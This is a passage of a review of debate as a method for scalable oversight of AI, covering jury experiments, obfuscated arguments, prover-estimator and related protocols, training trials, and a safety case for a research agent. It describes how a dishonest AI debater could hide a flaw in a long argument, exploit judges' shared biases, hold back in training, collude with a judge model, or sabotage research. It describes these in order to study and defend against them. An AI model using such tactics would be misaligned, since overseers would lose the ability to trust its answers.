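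Whether people or models judge better also depends on the task. Khan and colleagues found that people outperformed model judges in every format when the questions were about a story the judge could not read. On questions about public facts, models can draw on their training, and most of the larger ones scored far above people before reading any of the debate. An experiment with model judges could therefore underestimate or overestimate how much debate helps people.

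### Juries

Replacing a single judge with a panel might reduce the effect of individual bias. If three judges are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. This is 65% at *p* = 0.60 but only 43% at *p* = 0.45, so voting improves accuracy only when each judge is right more than half the time. If all three judges share the same mistaken belief, voting will not correct it.

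*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) is mainly about mistakes that judges share. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, it argues that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and that a jury could limit this if its members are diverse enough not to share them. A jury of similar judges would repeat the errors, whatever its size. The paper is theoretical and calls for testable solutions.

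Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of jury. To test human voting, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the experiment, without convening any panels. Under simple majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant (*p* = 0.028).

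Most of that 20-point rise came from the debate. Individuals across the study were right 58.6% of the time after reading a debate, and by the formula a majority of three would be right about 63% of the time. Simple majority voting therefore seems to have added around 4 points. Weighting votes by confidence produced two more correct answers across the 72 groups than a simple vote, too few to show that it is better.

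Discussing a debate after reading it did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In another experiment, groups of two to four people read the debate and then talked for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed the question with two model judges, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

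Larger panels of models did no better than small ones. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were told what to believe, their majority votes were right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven, a difference that could be due to chance. When three copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The researchers counted the roughly 4% of panels that failed to agree as wrong, which could explain much of that fall.

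When copies of the model discussed a debate without having to agree, those in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and those in the majority 8%. The pressure to conform led judges away from the right answer at least as much as toward it. In panels of seven, judges who held the right answer alone or in a minority gave it up 16.5% of the time, while judges in a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one 8.6% of the time.

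In seven-judge panels that mixed five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (*p* = 0.006), while panels of identical copies became slightly less accurate. This fits the prediction that a jury needs diversity more than size. However, the mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so it is unclear whether the different models or the different personas helped. Carro and colleagues did not test voting with mixed panels, and their human panels were not designed to compare similar judges with diverse ones.

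None of these juries faced a debater trying to exploit them. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for statements the researchers assigned, without information about the judges' beliefs. A debater trained to win over a jury would look for claims and arguments that mislead most of its members at once. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues consider this worst case crucial, and it remains untested.

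## Why might debate fail on harder problems, and have the repairs been tested?

The original case for debate assumes that an honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument. Experiments with human debaters in 2020 suggested that a liar can often build an argument whose flaw neither side can find. Theorists have since designed three debate protocols to address this problem and proved that each works under certain conditions. The first attempt to train language models on one of these protocols failed before the problem could arise.

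### An error that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems. To qualify, judges had to get five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could follow an argument but were unlikely to solve the problems themselves.

Dishonest debaters could avoid precise answers or change what their words meant halfway through, so Barnes and Christiano required debaters to state explicit claims, one of which, if disputed, became the subject of the next round. Debaters could also question a teammate of their opponent who had seen the debate only up to the statement being questioned. This made it harder for the opponent to give a vague statement a convenient meaning later.

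One dishonest strategy survived these changes. The liar gave a long argument with a fatal mistake that the opponent could not find. The liar doesn't need to know where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

Formal logic shows how to build an argument whose flaw is hard to find. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the "if" statement is false because F is false. If A is false, the "if" statement counts as true in formal logic, so A is the false one. An opponent who does not know whether A is true can't tell which assertion to attack. The liar can defend each assertion by splitting it in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of them false.

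The honest debater can still be sure that F is false if there is another way to know it. For example, a quick test shows that the huge number RSA-2048 is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. A liar could claim that the number is prime because it has no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but anyone who could always say which one would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this particular lie, since factoring is known to be hard. Physics is less clear-cut, because an expert may reject an answer based on long experience with similar problems and still be unable to say which step of someone else's argument is wrong.

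Suppose a proposer defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. Both debaters know there is a mistake but not where it is, so each step looks 99.9% likely to be right to them. Checking a step takes so much work that the judge can check only one. A judge who picks a step at random will find the mistake once in 1,000 tries. In the other 999, the step is correct and the proposer appears to have been honest.

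Now suppose another proposer defends a true answer with 1,000 correct steps, and a dishonest critic claims that one of them is wrong but can't say which. Again the judge checks a step and finds nothing wrong. A judge who started out 50% confident that the argument was sound should now be only 1/(1 + 0.999), or about 50.03%, confident. If critics must name a mistake to win, liars will win with obfuscated arguments, but if suspicion is enough, no long honest argument can succeed.

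A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument was suspicious. The reply was that an expert may find it hard to justify their suspicion to a layperson, especially if it amounts to a feeling that the approach is messy.

Barnes and Christiano could apparently build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes. The tactic was also less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a liar has easier tricks. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues still listed as an open question whether such arguments emerge in practice as predicted.

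### Writing out the whole argument

The problem disappears if the proposer writes out the whole argument in steps simple enough for a person to judge. As in the ledger debate with cross-examination, the critic points to one wrong step and the judge checks only that step. The critic finds the wrong step by predicting what a person would say about each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed this idea in 2023 as doubly-efficient debate, named for limiting the work of both the debaters and the judge.

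"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that the honest side can win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and that the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

One version allows for disagreement among people. Suppose the proposer reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because its methods are flawed. The proposer must estimate how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If the critic disputes this estimate, human raters examine the study, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

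This version needs more ratings when small changes in people's judgements could greatly change the final answer. Even if the answer can change by no more than the judgements do, the constants in the published protocol require millions of ratings of the disputed step. The theorem shows how the work required grows with the length of the argument, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of the total.

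The more serious limitation is that the proposer must be able to write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from 2024, explains that an argument can be short in a form a model can judge but impossibly long in a form a person can judge. If a model's reasoning has ten steps, and each step has to be broken into ten simpler ones, six times over, the written version has 10 million steps. In the 1,000-step example, the critic would have to settle every step itself, which is more work than anyone could do. Doubly-efficient debate therefore reduces what people must read, but debaters can't, as was hoped, examine one small part of a huge argument and leave the rest unwritten.

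### Estimating probabilities instead of naming the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims into smaller ones but gives the critic an easier task. The proposer, here called the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover gains if it is right about the direction and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to the size of the estimator's error. In the last round, a human judge decides what is true.

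In the 1,000-step example, the estimator can assume that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the one, so it gives every step a 0.999 probability of being right. If the prover picks a step at random and challenges 0.999 as too low, it gains 0.001 when the step is right and loses 0.999 when the step is wrong. Over 1,000 tries, it can expect to gain 999 × 0.001 and lose 1 × 0.999, for a net gain of zero. A dishonest prover that cannot find the mistake therefore gains nothing on average, even if the estimator cannot find it either.

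Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the estimator to a code reviewer who can't find a bug but knows where bugs are likely and asks for more tests there. The full protocol also checks each round's estimates against the previous round's. It offers larger rewards in later rounds, so an honest prover that eventually exposes an inconsistent estimator gains more than it lost earlier.

They proved that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can, on average, stop a dishonest prover from profiting. An honest prover can win if it can answer all its own subclaims and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cannot easily overturn the conclusion. If the argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true answer, but it still gives a liar no advantage. Stability is therefore a condition for debate to be useful, not for it to be safe. (An earlier version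 of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which came from the definition of stability. The version of July 2026 corrects it.)

The guarantee is practical only if each round splits an argument into a few subclaims, because the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs the estimator using a procedure that requires the right answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find it.

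### What makes an argument stable?

A review of medical research illustrates the difference between stable and unstable arguments. Suppose 99 studies have tested a drug, and a proposer claims that most found it effective. If the proposer counts 66 favourable studies, at least 17 of them must be wrong for the claim to be false. If it counts only 50, one error is enough. The table also includes the 1,000-step argument, in which every step must be right. The last column gives the chance that one random check will find an error if the conclusion is false.

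| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Sensitivity (ρ) | Chance that one check finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies are favourable | 17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |
| 50 of 99 studies are favourable | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| 1,000 steps that must all be right | 1 | 1,000 | At least 0.1% |

ρ measures how much small doubts can add up. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. If 66 studies are claimed to be favourable, checking ten at random would expose a false majority about 96% of the time. If only 50 are, a critic would have to check 48 of them to have the same chance of exposing it.

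Mathematical proofs are usually unstable in this sense because one bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They do not know how many important questions would fit into either group.

### Checking a random part of a stable argument

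In 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. If the critic shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on how much each one could affect the conclusion. The debate continues from that subclaim until it reaches a claim that a person can judge directly. The critic needs to understand how the argument fits together, but it doesn't need to know which subclaim is wrong.

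If the proposer's answer is false, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking another false claim, where ρ is the sensitivity. After *d* rounds, the chance of catching the lie is at least 1/ρᵈ. With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would catch the lie with 95% probability. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims.

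The 2025 guarantee holds on average over many questions and depends on the estimator adapting to whatever the prover does. In the new protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, regardless of what the other side does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier and more stable, but their paper is purely theoretical.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can get information about human judgement only by asking for verdicts. If the critic and judge can examine 100 steps of the 1,000-step argument between them, their probability of accepting a sound argument can be at most 10 percentage points higher than their probability of accepting some flawed one. This limit covers judgements the critic predicts as well as those people make, so doubly-efficient debate does not get around it. Li and colleagues suggest that progress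 on fragile arguments may require a different model of human judgement, or a protocol that uses the critic's own ability to solve problems.

It is also less clear than in 2023 that these guarantees need an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extended protocols with a single untrusted adviser to problems that depend on outside judgements. According to Li and colleagues, these protocols work if the result holds despite errors in a small fraction of the judgements, or if the judgements follow a particular algebraic pattern. The first condition is a form of stability, so removing the opponent does not solve the problem of fragile arguments.

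### Training small models on prover–estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) presented what they describe as the first experiment to train language models on prover–estimator debate. They used QuALITY, the collection of long stories and questions from the earlier reading experiments. Separate copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model played prover and estimator. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced human judges, with a majority vote over several checks.

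Training ran for up to 100 iterations. After each iteration, the estimator trained on the judges' labels for its subclaims to reduce the squared error of its probabilities. The prover trained by reinforcement learning only after every fifth iteration, so it received at most 20 updates.

Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors fluctuated throughout. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of its distance from the original model hardly changed. Larger models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 iterations took four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the story.

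Guan and Hou conclude that several of the theory's assumptions did not hold. The estimator did not learn reliable probabilities, the prover did not split claims sensibly or respond to its rewards, and the judges' feedback was noisy. They call the failure structural, not merely a matter of scale. But they list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates as limitations, and say the results do not refute the theory.

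The second assessment is better supported. A theorem about the best strategies in a game does not cover players that barely learn to play it. The prover hardly changed during training, so the experiment does not show that training led the models to a bad equilibrium. The researchers also did not build arguments with hidden flaws, so they did not test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. They described two comparison methods, direct answering and ordinary debate, but reported no results for either and no accuracy for final answers.

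The experiment does show that the protocol is hard to put into practice. A model has to split an ordinary question into relevant subclaims before anyone can reward it for doing so honestly. Guan and Hou recommend training the estimator first, on a curated set of subclaims, and testing hidden flaws only after both models learn reliably. Kenton and colleagues had more success training both sides on mathematics, but they used a much stronger model and a far simpler protocol.

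### A wider gap in skill

A model may also be too weak to oversee another even if the arguments contain no hidden errors. Engels and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) using four games between an overseer and a stronger model, including debate. They measured the models' general ability with Elo ratings, then estimated how a model's rating in each game rises with its general ability. In their mathematical model, game ratings stay flat for systems too weak to play and level off for systems that have mastered the game.

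They then calculated how well a chain of overseers would work, in which each trusted model supervises a stronger one that becomes the next overseer. With a total gap of about 400 Elo points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for finding deliberately planted flaws in code, and 9.4% for a war game. These rates fell further as the gap widened.

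Debate did best by a wide margin, but it still failed nearly half the time. The figures come from fitted curves and particular games, so they are not forecasts for real systems. They are also less relevant to debates between copies of one model, because the debaters are evenly matched. But using copies does not narrow the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge.

### What a claim of honesty would require

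Even if a debate protocol overcame all these problems, a developer would still need to show that a model trained with it would be honest in use. Buhl and colleagues, then at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched such an argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to sabotage it. They define honesty as giving correct answers, and their argument depends on four claims.

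The developer must first show that training has taught both debaters to play close to their best. Rewards that have stopped rising are not enough to show this, since the debaters may be stuck or deliberately avoiding some winning arguments. One proposed check is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic against it. If the proposer's reward does not fall much, that is some evidence that it was not holding back. Buhl and colleagues are unsure whether ordinary training methods can reach near-optimal play in a realistic time.

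Playing well must also lead to correct answers. Buhl and colleagues imagine an exhaustive debate that explores every argument and reply, which would be far too large to run. A real debate has to reach nearly the same result, and that result has to be correct. The exhaustive debate could reach a wrong answer if a debater uses one word with different meanings in different parts of an argument. Judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but a model can learn to exploit a bias that most judges share. In the proposed system a model imitates the human judges, so the developer would also have to show that the imitation is accurate and that the imitating model isn't colluding with the debaters.

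The agent must then stay honest after deployment. It will meet new situations, and it may have behaved well only because it was in training. Buhl and colleagues would therefore keep training it by debate during deployment.

The remaining errors must also be too few to cause serious harm. The agent would work in an isolated data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and send out a research paper. The developer would use the paper only if it passed repeated debates, and would then reset the data centre. If the agent takes 5,000 actions and 0.2% of them are bad, the developer should expect about ten bad actions. It would have to show that successful sabotage takes considerably more than that. This reasoning fails if a single bad action could be disastrous.

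### Tasks without an answer key

The experiments with stories, mathematics and code relied on answer keys, even when the judges could not see them. Without a key, a developer would have seen the reward rise in Google DeepMind's one-sided baseline but missed that accuracy was falling. People's own opinions would be a poor check on the outcome of a task that nobody can mark, because debate is meant for cases where those opinions are unreliable.

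Researchers can test human judges on mathematics problems with known answers, but judges who do well on these may still be biased about other subjects. Buhl and colleagues point out that checking for known biases would not reveal unknown ones. They limit their proposed system to questions that don't depend on value judgements.

Some tasks don't have one correct answer. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent carrying out a social science project, which involves many choices that reasonable researchers could make differently. The agent might also calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups and then write only about the most surprising one. Every number in the paper could be accurate, so a debate about whether each statement is true might not reveal a problem. A critic could object to how the agent chose its result, but the judge would then have to decide what counts as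 good research practice. Even in their physics debates, Barnes and Christiano needed a separate person to settle what ambiguous questions meant.

Such tasks may still suit the newer protocols better than mathematics does, because their conclusions often rest on many pieces of evidence and can hold despite a few errors. If so, the theory is most promising for questions where experiments are hardest to score. Researchers could begin with empirical questions whose answers are already known and measure how often the arguments for those answers are stable.
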